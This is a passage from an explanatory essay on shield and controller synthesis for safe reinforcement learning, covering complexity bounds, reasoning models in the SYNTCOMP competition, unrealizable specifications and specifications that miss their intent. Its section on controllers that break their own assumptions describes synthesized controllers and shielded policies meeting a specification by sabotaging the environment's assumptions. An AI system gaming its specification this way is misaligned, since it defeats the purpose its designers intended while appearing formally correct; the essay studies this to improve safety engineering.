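Some tools explore only the promising part of a model. The largest case in the *Technical Report* (2016) on directed controller synthesis had about $8.9 \times 10^{2734}$ states, and a guided search found a controller with 2,503 states in 29 minutes. But such a search needs to find only one working controller. In one case study, the search ignored options such as processing several workpieces at once, and a shield built this way would block them.

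Designers can shrink a model by leaving out features that don't affect safety, and the reductions multiply. Leaving out a ten-level battery gauge and a choice of five packages makes a drone's model 50 times smaller. But designers can misjudge which features affect safety. If a low battery makes the drone slower to get out of the way, a model without the gauge may no longer cover everything the real drone can do. A cautious designer could assume that the drone is always at its slowest, but this would make the shield stricter.

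For some systems, engineers can prove that parts of the model need no synthesis. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, 2020) does this for the Eerste Heinenoordtunnel, a Dutch road tunnel whose model has $1.87 \times 10^{226}$ states. The requirements state which conditions an action needs, as in "the barrier may close only if the traffic light is red". Synthesis is needed only where such rules could form a circle, with one component waiting for a second that is waiting for the first. Elsewhere, the rules as written are already the least restrictive supervisor.

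This shortcut cut the problem from 492 component models to 157 and from 1,668 requirements to 1,312. Synthesis then took 19.4 seconds. On the full model, one leading method ran out of memory, though it had only 4 gigabytes. Another produced a set of supervisors in about 220 seconds, but the check that they wouldn't block each other ran out of memory. The shortcut requires engineers to write the model in a particular form, with components that share no events.

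**Composing small shields.** The computation needed to build a shield grows exponentially with the number of variables, so building several small shields can take far less computation than building one large one. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) considers a line of ten cars in which each car must stay between 0 and 200 metres behind the car in front. The whole line has 19 variables (ten speeds and nine distances). A shield for one car needs only three: its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. If every variable had 20 possible values, the small shield would cover 8,000 combinations and the large one about $5 \times 10^{24}$.

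Splitting the problem into one shield per car isn't enough, however. A car can't stop the one behind from hitting it, and after a crash it can no longer control its distance to the car in front. Most cars therefore have no shield that works in every case. Brorholt and colleagues let each car's shield assume that the car behind won't hit it. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption. That shield guarantees what the next car's shield assumes, and so on up the line. Because the assumptions aren't circular, the small shields together make the whole line safe. Synthesis time fell from hours to seconds.

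People have to supply the guarantees that the shields exchange. This is easy for cars in a line but may not be for ten objects that move freely on a grid. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) applies a similar division to agents that see only part of their surroundings and builds the pieces in parallel.

**Computing the shield as the system runs.** A shield only has to cover states the system might reach. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute the risk of each action over only the next few steps. They do this while the agent is on its way to its next decision, for example while a robot crosses a corridor before choosing a turn.

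This helps less if many objects are close together. In two steps, an object on a grid can reach up to 13 cells, so the agent and two nearby objects can reach up to 2,197 joint positions, while ten objects can reach about 138 billion. Könighofer and colleagues list two further drawbacks. The agent may arrive somewhere with no good options because the danger lay beyond the shield's horizon. The computing time also has no upper limit, so the agent must be able to wait, which a hovering drone can do but an aeroplane can't.

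*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that builds shields in advance and combines them as a robot moves. For 20 possible obstacles, it builds 20 shields, one for each obstacle, instead of one for each of the more than a million possible combinations. When the robot discovers some of these obstacles, the method keeps the moves that all the relevant shields permit, removes states with no moves left, and repeats until nothing changes. Preparing the shields took a few minutes, and combining them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. The guarantee has no time limit, but the robot has to treat everything beyond the range of its sensors as unsafe.

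Synthesis can even leave out the environment. In *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies*, Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) compute a controller whose actions carry conditions, such as "assign the task to processor 1 if that processor isn't busy". Their tool must then verify the conditions for each actual system, which adds back some of the computation.

### The two exponentials in the specification

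In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that LTL synthesis is 2-EXPTIME-complete. For a formula of length $n$, the time needed in the worst case grows roughly like

$2^{2^n}$

An example shows where the two exponentials come from. A controller receives a list of $n$-bit codes, then one final code, and must answer whether the final code was on the list. The LTL formula for this only has to compare two codes bit by bit, so it stays short as $n$ grows.

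The first exponential is the number of possible $n$-bit codes, $2^n$. A machine that could guess which entry on the list will match the last code would need to store only that entry, so about $2^n$ states would be enough. A real controller can't predict the last code, so it has to store the whole set of codes on the list. There are $2^{2^n}$ possible sets, which is the second exponential. For $n = 5$ there are 32 codes and about 4.3 billion sets, and for $n = 10$ there are 1,024 codes and more than $10^{308}$ sets.

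Classical synthesis tools go through the same two steps. They can first translate the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible runs on the same input and may be exponentially larger than the formula. They then need a deterministic automaton, which tracks all those runs at once and may be exponentially larger again. The tools solve the safety game on this second automaton, or a more general game if the formula includes liveness.

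No AI will ever find an algorithm that is fast on every LTL specification, because LTL synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. This bound doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, whereas NP-hard problems are known to lack fast algorithms only if P ≠ NP. It rests on the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which implies that some problems take doubly exponential time whatever algorithm one uses. The proof constructs a problem that no faster program can solve, because the correct answer for a program's own code is the opposite of the answer that program gives. Pnueli and Rosner showed that LTL synthesis can encode every problem solvable in doubly exponential time, so it must be just as hard.

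But this describes the worst case, and the specifications engineers write may be much easier. Engineers can also restrict the specifications they write.

*On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (Arteche and Hermo, 2021) examines safety specifications that consist of a starting condition and a rule that must always hold, where the rule's only time operator is "next". "Never two grants at once" and "after a request, a grant at the next step" both have this form. Deciding whether a controller exists for such a specification takes single exponential time, because the controller only has to remember the last few steps. With five on/off signals and rules that span three steps, there are $2^{15}$, or 32,768, histories to consider.

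The restriction rules out "eventually", so the engineer has to set a deadline instead, and long deadlines greatly increase the number of histories to track. Rules that span ten steps would give $2^{50}$ histories, unless the engineer adds a timer, as in the hot-water tank. Finkbeiner and colleagues note that turning a freely written safety formula into a deterministic automaton can still cause a doubly exponential blow-up.

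**GR(1).** Generalized Reactivity(1), which Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced in 2006, keeps some liveness. Besides safety rules for both sides, a GR(1) specification has the form

$(GF\,a_1 \wedge \dots \wedge GF\,a_m) \rightarrow (GF\,g_1 \wedge \dots \wedge GF\,g_n)$

where $GF$ means "again and again, for ever". If the environment keeps doing its part (the $a$'s), the controller must keep reaching its goals (the $g$'s). The algorithm repeats the backward step from the safety game in three nested loops. According to *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025), the number of these steps is only quadratic. The total time is still exponential in the specification, because every on/off variable doubles the number of states.

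A standard test for synthesis is the arbiter that decides which component of a chip may send data next over ARM's AMBA bus. The test's specification is based on an industrial one by ARM, according to *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015). *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) used GR(1) synthesis to produce an arbiter for 16 components in about five minutes. But Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov point out in *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) that synthesis time and controller size had risen steeply with the number of components. They instead looked for a single design that would work for any number of components, and synthesized a model with 14 states in about an hour.

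Engineers have to translate some properties into extra automata to fit them into GR(1). Because GR(1) specifications have an if-then form, a controller can also satisfy one by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions, instead of achieving its own goals. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), which includes tests on robot hardware, found that one way of describing the outcomes of a robot's actions could produce formally correct supervisors with states from which the robot could never reach its goal. Its method therefore audits the supervisor after synthesis.

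**Rules about numbers.** Ordinary LTL deals only with statements that are true or false, so a rule that compares speeds or temperatures needs a richer logic. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, give an example in which the environment picks a whole number $x$ and the policy answers with $y$:

- If $x$ is below 10, the next $y$ must be above 9.
- If $x$ is 10 or more, $y$ must be at most $x$.

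The variable $x$ can take infinitely many values, but these fall into only a few cases, according to which comparisons the controller can make true. The method replaces the numbers with these cases and solves an ordinary LTL problem. Suppose $x$ is 5 and then 10, and the policy outputs 11 in response to the 10. The first rule requires an output greater than 9 and the second requires one of at most 10, so the shield substitutes 10, the only number that satisfies both.

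This works only for kinds of arithmetic in which an algorithm can decide whether the relevant statements are true. Some earlier methods might never finish, and others had to call a solver at every step while the system ran. *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, 2024) avoids these calls by computing the functions that turn each case back into a number in advance.

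### Reasoning models enter the competition

The annual synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, shows how well tools handle unrestricted LTL. In 2025 it had 1,586 problems, and each tool could use up to 60 minutes and 160 gigabytes of memory per problem. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297, and the runner-up, SemML, solved 1,295.

In May 2026, *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reported that general-purpose reasoning models had beaten both tools. Its method has four steps:

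1. The language model receives the formal specification, without the comments and names that might hint at the answer.
2. It writes a circuit in Verilog, a standard hardware language. The circuit is either a controller or, if the model concludes that no controller can exist, a strategy by which the environment always wins.
3. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of the circuit, either proves that the circuit is correct or produces a run on which it fails.
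4. The language model receives the failing run and repairs the circuit.

The table gives the number of problems solved, out of 1,586.

| Model | First attempt | After one counterexample round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the problems, compared with 82% for ltlsynt. Its first-attempt successes were 640 controllers and 752 proofs that no controller exists, so it did well on both kinds of problem. With reasoning turned off, its first-attempt successes fell from 1,392 to 123. The advantage over dedicated tools was largest on big problems. On 57 designs at the largest size in the competition, each dedicated tool solved 19, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 38 and GPT-5.5 about 41.

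Two months earlier, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, finding that GPT-5 solved 229 problems, far fewer than ltlsynt. *Natural Synthesis* lists this result as 229 out of 1,586, which makes the contrast look greater than it was. Egolf and colleagues used only the 433 problems labelled as having a controller, so GPT-5 solved 53% of the problems it attempted.

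GPT-5 is an older model, and it also had a much less generous set-up, with one query per problem, a medium reasoning setting and no counterexamples. It ran out of tokens on 72 problems and made syntax errors on 51. Another 40 answers were wrong, and the model checker ran out of time on 41. GPT-5 solved fewer problems, only 150, when it had to write circuits in AIGER, a low-level format that lists individual logic gates.

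The dedicated tools have meanwhile improved. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) reports circuits for 1,375 of 1,585 competition problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. A faster mode that accepts larger circuits found 1,392, the same number as GPT-5.5's first attempt. The new SemML builds the automaton a piece at a time, uses machine learning to guess which piece matters next, and stops as soon as it has enough to win the game. It may therefore never have to build the full automaton, whose size would be doubly exponential.

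GPT-5.5's lead after two rounds of feedback is therefore about 90 problems over the best dedicated tool, or 75 over its fast mode, instead of 170 over the 2025 winner. These are still hard problems, since the four tools Křetínský and colleagues compared all solved 924 of the 1,585 in under ten seconds. The comparison is rough because the language models ran on different, undisclosed hardware. The problems are also public, so the models may have seen some solutions in training, which could inflate their scores but doesn't make a checked circuit less correct.

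### When a controller is guessed and then checked

Unlike a synthesis algorithm, GPT-5.5 has no proof of correctness. As with a gatekeeper that checks certificates, the assurance comes entirely from the model checker and the software that translates the Verilog for it.

In theory, checking a controller is much easier than synthesizing one. Checking belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, although they may still take exponential time. In practice, it has become a bottleneck. *Natural Synthesis* gave the checker ten minutes per circuit and attributes a significant fraction of the unsolved cases to timeouts. Controllers from dedicated tools can also be hard to check independently. In Egolf and colleagues' experiments, the checker failed to finish on 42 of the 396 controllers that ltlsynt produced. Those 42 still have the guarantee that comes with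 ltlsynt's algorithm, whereas a language model's circuit has no guarantee until the checker finishes.

The code-list example shows why a good guess doesn't remove the computational burden. A few lines of Verilog can describe a correct controller for codes of any length. The controller keeps one bit of memory for each possible code and sets that bit when the code arrives. For 40-bit codes, it would need about 137 gigabytes of memory, and a checker that tried every possible state of that memory would never finish. The checker would instead need a general argument for why the design works, which it would have to find or be given.

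The competition asks for only one controller, which is a further problem for shields. A shield built from a single safe controller would permit only one action in each state, leaving the policy nothing to decide, though the controller could still serve as a verified backup. To obtain a proper shield, a language model could instead propose a set of states, and a checker could confirm that from each of them some action keeps the system in the set whatever the environment does. For the robot on the cliff, {2, 3, 4} passes this check, but {1, 3, 4} fails because a step away from position 1 can end at 2, outside the set.

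Any guessed set of safe states that meets the condition gives a safe shield, and checking it takes one pass instead of many. But the shield may be stricter than necessary. With {2, 3, 4}, for example, it would stop the robot from staying at position 2, which the full winning region allows. A poor guess may also fail the check, leaving the shield unverified.

Other fields already combine untrusted search with trusted checking. AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs in mathematics. Claude has done the same for software, with proofs about 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic announced in October 2026. People can accept such a proof without trusting the AI, but they still have to check that it proves the statement they care about.

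Such proofs could also offer a way past the checking bottleneck. A formal proof contains the argument that a controller is correct, whereas a model checker given only a circuit has to search for that argument. If language models wrote a proof along with each controller, checking could take much less computation. This would help most where a short general argument exists, and there may be none for ten objects that can all interfere with each other.

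The competition results also leave the effect of environment size largely untested, because the problems are formulas without a separate detailed model of a physical system. A more informative test would be to produce a verified controller for a named industrial system, with the model and specification fixed in advance. The Heinenoord tunnel is a useful baseline. Dedicated synthesis produced a controller for it in 2020, but only after engineers had written the model in a form that kept its parts loosely connected. Collision avoidance for a dozen aircraft in the same airspace would be harder, because every aircraft can affect every other. If a language model produced a controller for such a system that an independent checker accepted, and every dedicated tool had failed, that would be strong evidence that guessing and checking extends synthesis to realistic environments. Researchers should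 publish the checking time for four, eight and twelve aircraft, because better guesses would make little difference if that time grew a thousandfold with each step.

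## When no controller can satisfy the specification

Faster synthesis doesn't help if no controller can satisfy the specification. A specification is unrealizable if, for every controller, some behaviour that the environment model permits leads to a violation. Rodríguez and colleagues note that the winning region is then empty and nobody can construct a shield.

A small change does this to the robot on the cliff. Originally the wind pushed it 0 or 1 step toward the edge each turn. Suppose the wind now pushes it 0 or 2 steps. The robot can regain only one step per turn, so it can never do better than to step away:

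| Position | After stepping away | After a gust | The algorithm removes it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | fall | pass 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | pass 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | pass 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | pass 3 |

The first pass removes position 1 because even the best move there can end in a fall. The second pass removes position 2 because a gust can take the robot from there to 1. The third pass removes positions 3 and 4 because a gust takes the robot from either of them to 2, and no positions are left.

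### Proving that no controller exists

The computation also yields a winning strategy for the environment, which researchers call a counter-strategy. Here, the counter-strategy is to blow every turn. A robot that starts at position 4 and always steps away drops to 2, then to 1, and falls on the third turn. No other way of moving does better. The counter-strategy proves that the specification is unrealizable, because any controller that met the specification would have to survive it. A checker only has to confirm that the counter-strategy beats every sequence of moves.

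GPT-5.5's 752 proofs of unrealizability in *Natural Synthesis* were strategies of this kind. The competition's records listed 419 problems as unrealizable, so at least 333 of the proofs settled problems with no recorded status.

A counter-strategy shows how the environment wins but not which requirements are in conflict. To find those, tools compute an unrealizable core, a set of requirements that no controller can meet together but that becomes realizable if any one is dropped. The simplest method goes through the requirements one by one and discards each one whose removal leaves the rest unrealizable. This works because adding a requirement never makes an unrealizable specification realizable.

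Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, give the example of a lift in a three-storey building. Three of its rules form a core:

- The lift starts on the first floor.
- It doesn't move up unless somebody has pressed a button.
- It visits the second floor again and again.

If nobody ever presses a button, the lift can't leave the first floor. The full specification has six cores, and only the rule about moving up is in all of them, so an engineer who wanted to fix the specification by changing a single rule would have to change that one. The synthesis tool in *Spectra* (2019) highlights a core in the engineer's text and lets the engineer step through the counter-strategy.

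Maoz and Shalom also examined 227 specifications that third-year students had written for Lego robots. Forty were unrealizable. A typical core contained about 5 of some 25 requirements, which narrows the search for the mistake. But 28 of the 40 specifications had more than one core, and four had at least 100, so resolving one conflict often leaves others.

### Adding an assumption

An engineer can make a specification realizable by assuming more about the environment or by requiring less of the system, as *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) explains. On the cliff, it is enough to assume that gusts never come twice running:

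$G\,(\mathit{gust} \rightarrow X\,\neg\mathit{gust})$

The algorithm in *Efficient Reactive Synthesis* (2024) derives an assumption of this form from an unrealizable core. The robot's state must now include whether a gust has just blown. Positions 2, 3 and 4 become safe again. Position 1 is safe only right after a gust, because the next turn is then certain to be calm. From position 2, the robot moves to 3, a gust pushes it to 1, and the calm turn that follows lets it return to 2.

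If the assumption is wrong, the second gust pushes the robot over the edge. An algorithm can find an assumption that would make the specification realizable, but someone who knows the wind conditions has to judge whether that assumption is true. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) therefore uses the counter-strategy to generate candidate assumptions and lets the user choose among them.

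There is often no single best assumption to make about the environment. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) describe a system that must eventually grant every request but must not issue a grant right after a "cancel" signal. The environment can make this impossible by cancelling all the time. Assuming that it never cancels solves the problem, but the resulting system would ignore the signal. It is better to assume that every request is eventually followed by a moment without a cancel. There are infinitely many sufficient assumptions between that one and a slightly weaker one that is not sufficient. They prove that a weakest assumption may not exist, and that one natural version of the search for a smallest one is NP-hard. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) avoids this problem by using different criteria. The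 assumption must be sufficient, the environment must be able to meet it whatever the system does, and it must not rule out any way the two could cooperate to satisfy the specification. An algorithm can find such assumptions in polynomial time once it has the game graph.

After an assumption fails, a synthesized controller may do worse than it needs to. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If one plane too many arrives, the specification no longer requires anything, so the system may stop serving any of the planes. Ignoring the extra plane or responding a little more slowly would be better, but standard synthesis does not favor either response.

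### Controllers that break their own assumptions

Adding an assumption also lets a controller meet its specification by making that assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win as long as none of his players gets injured, and then injures one himself.

Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a small maze with a narrow passage. The specification requires the controlled robot to keep visiting two corners and assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two. Under a sensible strategy, each robot waits for the other to clear the passage. A standard tool instead sent the controlled robot to one of the other robot's corners and left it there forever. The other robot could then no longer visit both of its corners, which violated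 the assumption, so the controller was formally correct even though it never completed its own task.

Majumdar and colleagues fix this by requiring that the environment always remain able to meet its liveness assumptions. Their algorithm has the same time complexity as ordinary GR(1) synthesis. Another solution is to use only assumptions that no controller strategy can make false, which *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls ensurable. The assumption about gusts is ensurable because the robot can't affect the wind. Assumptions about how people or other machines will behave often aren't, and a policy behind a shield could exploit them if its permitted actions influence that behavior.

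### Accepting some risk

The assumption about gusts treats a second gust as impossible, when it may only be rare. Suppose instead that a gust comes with probability 0.01 each turn, independently of earlier turns. A robot at position 4 that always steps away falls within three turns only if all three bring a gust, which has probability

$0.01^3 = 10^{-6}$

The probability of a fall is about 0.1% over 1,000 turns, about 1% over 10,000 turns, and 63% over a million turns. If each turn lasts a second, the robot falls after less than 12 days on average. This robot only steps away from the edge, so a robot that had to work nearer the edge would be at greater risk.

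These figures depend heavily on the gusts being independent. If a gust still starts with probability 0.01 but each one has an even chance of being followed by another, the three-turn probability is $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.0025$, which is 2,500 times as high.

For some hazards, there is little alternative to assuming some limit on them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of faulty sensors. A model in which sensors never fail is too optimistic, but no useful controller is possible if they could fail at any time.

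### Weakening the requirements

When a shield can't be built because there is no safe action, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends lowering the safety requirements if possible. Recent work automates this while the system is running. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and stay off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. No controller can do both at once, so the original specification assumes that high water and methane never coincide.

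If high water and methane do coincide, a monitor detects this and pauses the agent. A program that learns logical rules then weakens the assumption to fit what has happened, and a synthesis tool checks whether the specification is still realizable. It isn't, so the program also weakens the guarantee so that the pump has to run at high water only if there is no methane. The tool then synthesizes a new shield, and engineers can read exactly what has changed.

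In tests where methane and high water could coincide, a learner with this adaptive shield always met the repaired requirements, while one with a fixed shield for the original requirements never did. Their rewards were similar, at −765 and −747. A fixed controller synthesized from the repaired specification also met the repaired requirements, but its reward was lower, at −1,018. In the submarine game Seaquest, oxygen ran out faster than the shield's model allowed. The repair kept the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen but dropped the requirement to reach some depths.

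The perfect scores measure compliance with the weakened rules, so they are less impressive than they look. The repaired pump specification permits a flood as long as there is methane. That may well be the right choice, but the people responsible for the mine should make it beforehand. Repair can also come too late, because the gust that disproves the assumption may be the one that pushes the robot off the cliff. Georgescu and colleagues also warn that the repair loop can be slow for large specifications, and not every system can pause while it runs.

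Designers can instead decide in advance how the system should degrade. Bloem and colleagues describe controllers that tolerate up to $k$ violations of an assumption, provided that the system then has enough time to recover. A robot that keeps stepping away from the edge survives two gusts in a row if it starts at position 4, ending at 1, but falls if it starts at 2. To tolerate one violation, the shield would have to keep the robot further from the edge, leaving it less freedom to move. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) describes how to search for controllers that satisfy the original requirements on as many input sequences as possible. Over three turns, a robot that starts at 4 can survive seven of the eight possible gust patterns. But this count gives every pattern the same weight, however likely it is.

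### Narrowing the task

Some specifications are unrealizable only because they cover too much time or too many starting points. With strong gusts, a robot that starts at position 3 or 4 can always survive two turns, so a controller exists for a two-turn task from those positions. A longer ledge guarantees survival for more turns, but not forever. With 100 positions, the wind can still force a fall on turn 99.

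Changing the environment may help more. If engineers put up a windbreak that shelters position 4, the winning region becomes {3, 4}, and the robot is safe forever as long as it doesn't start at 1 or 2. But the shield then has to keep the robot in the shelter, so it can't do any work outside. If it took one step toward the edge, to 3, a gust could push it to 1 and the next gust could push it over.

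The universal controllers of Finkbeiner and colleagues make this kind of narrowing explicit by attaching conditions on the environment to their actions. Their guarantee applies only to environments for which some controller exists.

### Liveness, hidden state and several agents

**Liveness.** Requiring progress as well as safety can make the specification unrealizable even for the original, mild cliff. Suppose the robot must end a turn at position 4 again and again. If the wind blows every turn, the robot never falls, but it never gets beyond position 3. Assuming that calm turns keep coming solves the problem, since the robot can hold its position in the wind and gain a step in each calm turn. But this is a liveness assumption, and Bloem and colleagues point out that no monitor can detect when such an assumption has failed.

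Georgescu and colleagues required that high water always eventually clears, but this specification was unrealizable because methane could persist forever and keep the pump off. They had to assume that two consecutive methane-free steps would occur again and again. Without the realizability check, the controller would have depended on this assumption without anyone having written it down.

**Hidden state.** If the sensors don't reveal the exact state, a shield can track every state the system might be in and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. On the mild cliff, if the sensors show only that the robot is at 1 or 2, the shield permits only a step away from the cliff. Sometimes no action is safe in every possible state. If a robot must step left or right, and its sensors show that there is a cliff one step away but not on which side, the shield can permit neither step, although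 one of them is safe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) shows that this tracking requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. But a model with 20 states has more than a million sets of possible states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* uses smaller shields to limit the size of these sets.

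Some questions about hidden state are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, consider a broad class of requirements that includes liveness. It is undecidable whether a controller can meet such a requirement with at least a given probability, such as 99%, even if the controller has only finite memory. It is also undecidable in general whether a controller can meet one with probability 1, but if the controller has finite memory, as every real one does, the question is decidable and answering it takes exponential time.

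Specifications that require only safety are easier to decide. According to *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009), exponential time is enough to decide whether a controller can stay safe with probability 1. *Revelations* (2024) adds that if controllers can stay safe with probability arbitrarily close to 1, then some controller stays safe with probability exactly 1. The same isn't true of reaching a goal, where it is undecidable whether controllers can get arbitrarily close to probability 1. Shields with a finite horizon avoid undecidability because there are only finitely many plans to compare, though there may be far too many in practice.

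**Several agents.** In 1990, Pnueli and Rosner proved that LTL synthesis is undecidable even for two components if neither can observe the other's inputs. *Parameterized Synthesis* (2014) outlines the proof. The specification requires both components to print the steps of a computer program's run and compares their outputs. Neither component can observe how far the other has got, so they are guaranteed to satisfy the specification only if both print the true run. Deciding whether suitable components exist would then mean deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

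*Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) reports Finkbeiner and Schewe's result that synthesis is undecidable for an arrangement of components exactly when two of them can each receive information from the environment that is hidden from the other. In the decidable arrangements, the components can be ranked by how much they know, as *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014) explains. One central shield that sees everything its agents see is therefore much easier to synthesize than separate shields with private information. For separate shields, a tool can still search for controllers up to a fixed size, but finding none doesn't prove that the specification is unrealizable, because a larger controller may exist.

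### Obstacle or early warning?

An unrealizable specification may be an early warning that a task can't be made safe, or a false alarm that keeps a useful system out of service. The difference depends on whether the counter-strategy could happen in reality, since a sound model may permit events that never occur. For example, a lift specification may be unrealizable because the model allows for nobody ever pressing a button again, which is not a good reason to leave the lift unbuilt. In a real mine, however, methane and high water can occur together, and a synthesis tool can reveal the conflict before it causes an explosion.

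In the mine example, the original specification was realizable only because it assumed that the dangerous case would never occur. An engineer can easily avoid the tool's warning by adding an assumption just to get a controller, but that assumption may hide the hazard that the tool would otherwise have found.

For machines in closed settings, the early-warning view seems better, because conflicts are usually small enough to inspect and engineers can check the missing assumption. A finding of unrealizability is much less informative in open settings. A reckless driver can hit a car that has already stopped, so "never be in a collision" is unrealizable on almost any public road. If nearly every task there is unrealizable, the finding doesn't help designers distinguish dangerous tasks from ordinary ones. It only rules out an absolute guarantee, and designers must then decide which risk or assumption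 they can defend.

Better evidence would come from industrial specifications collected before anyone repairs them. Maoz and Shalom's students had no previous experience with LTL, and their specifications may not resemble those that engineers write. For each unrealizable industrial specification, researchers could check whether the counter-strategy appears in operating records, whether the assumption engineers added to repair it held in service, and how much of the task the final controller could still do. Unrealizability is mainly an obstacle if most counter-strategies never occur and the added assumptions hold for years, but it is a warning that engineers should act on before deployment if similar systems without shields have accidents that follow the counter-strategies.

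## Can the safety requirement be written down?

A synthesis tool reports when no controller can meet a specification. It can't detect when a controller meets the specification but does something nobody wanted, because it checks the controller only against the formula. A system with a valid proof may therefore still be dangerous.

### Valid proofs of the wrong property

Some specifications are incomplete. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists $a$ and $b$ have in common. It required that no element appear twice in the result $r$, and that

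$x \in r \rightarrow (x \in a \wedge x \in b)$

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check found the flaw by altering a correct answer and testing whether the specification rejected the altered version. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct answer is [2, 3], but the specification also accepts an empty list. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes this.

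The same thing happens in larger programs. In 2026 an AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean (2026) presents a theorem that decompressing what the program has compressed returns the original data, given a large enough size limit. The theorem doesn't cover a file that an attacker has made by other means. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes 105 million runs of the program, which found no memory errors in the application code but did find a way to make it stop working. The post attributes this flaw to a missing specification. A second bug was in Lean's runtime software, which the proof assumes to be correct.

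Other specifications mistranslate the intended rule. The rule for the robot on the cliff is "always, the position is at least 1". If the formula omits G, the symbol for "always", it applies only to the first moment, so a robot that starts at position 3 and walks over the edge satisfies it. Experts make translation errors too. Symbolic Software (2026), which is in a public dispute with the developer of a verified cryptographic library, reported two errors in the library's mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard.

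The hardest cases involve a concept with no agreed formal definition, such as misinformation, which is Dickson's example. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, and it isn't clear whether a rule against misinformation should forbid that. People will agree that the specification in the empty-list example needs repair, but they may keep disagreeing about the photograph, and no translation method can settle the disagreement.

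### DNA synthesis

Dickson thinks "harmful DNA" is hard to define formally. A sequence might be harmful because it encodes a new virus, or because someone inserts it into a human cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to decide which sequences are safe. A biosafety board, for example, would draw up a list $L$ of permitted sequences, and the synthesizer would have to satisfy

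$G\,(\mathit{synthesize}(s) \rightarrow s \in L)$

This rule is easy to state and check. But it relies on the board's judgement of the biology, which no proof covers, and a laboratory that needs a new sequence has to wait for the board's review.

Ammann proposes a rule that could also handle new sequences. A program would pair every protein a virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair would let the virus in. The model would cover only a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius. She argues that if no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect people, so nobody has to predict how ill it would make them.

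Ammann acknowledges that such a rule would exclude some helpful gene therapies. A simpler test of whether proteins bind to human cells would also flag many useful drugs. She therefore proposes developing antibodies against the flagged proteins and refusing to synthesize only those fragments for which no antibody can work. She concedes that all this is beyond current capabilities.

One commenter raised a stronger objection than the lost therapies, arguing that proving a sequence harmless means ruling out every indirect way it could do damage, in a field much murkier than software. Ammann's rule closes one route, but it doesn't cover Dickson's CRISPR example, where a person gets the sequence into the cell, or a virus that kills crops. "Cannot enter human cells unaided" may be a good specification for one hazard, but it is an incomplete specification of "cannot harm people". The list avoids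 this problem because it doesn't depend on a definition of harm, and unlike Ammann's rule, a manufacturer could adopt it now.

### Somebody else's database server

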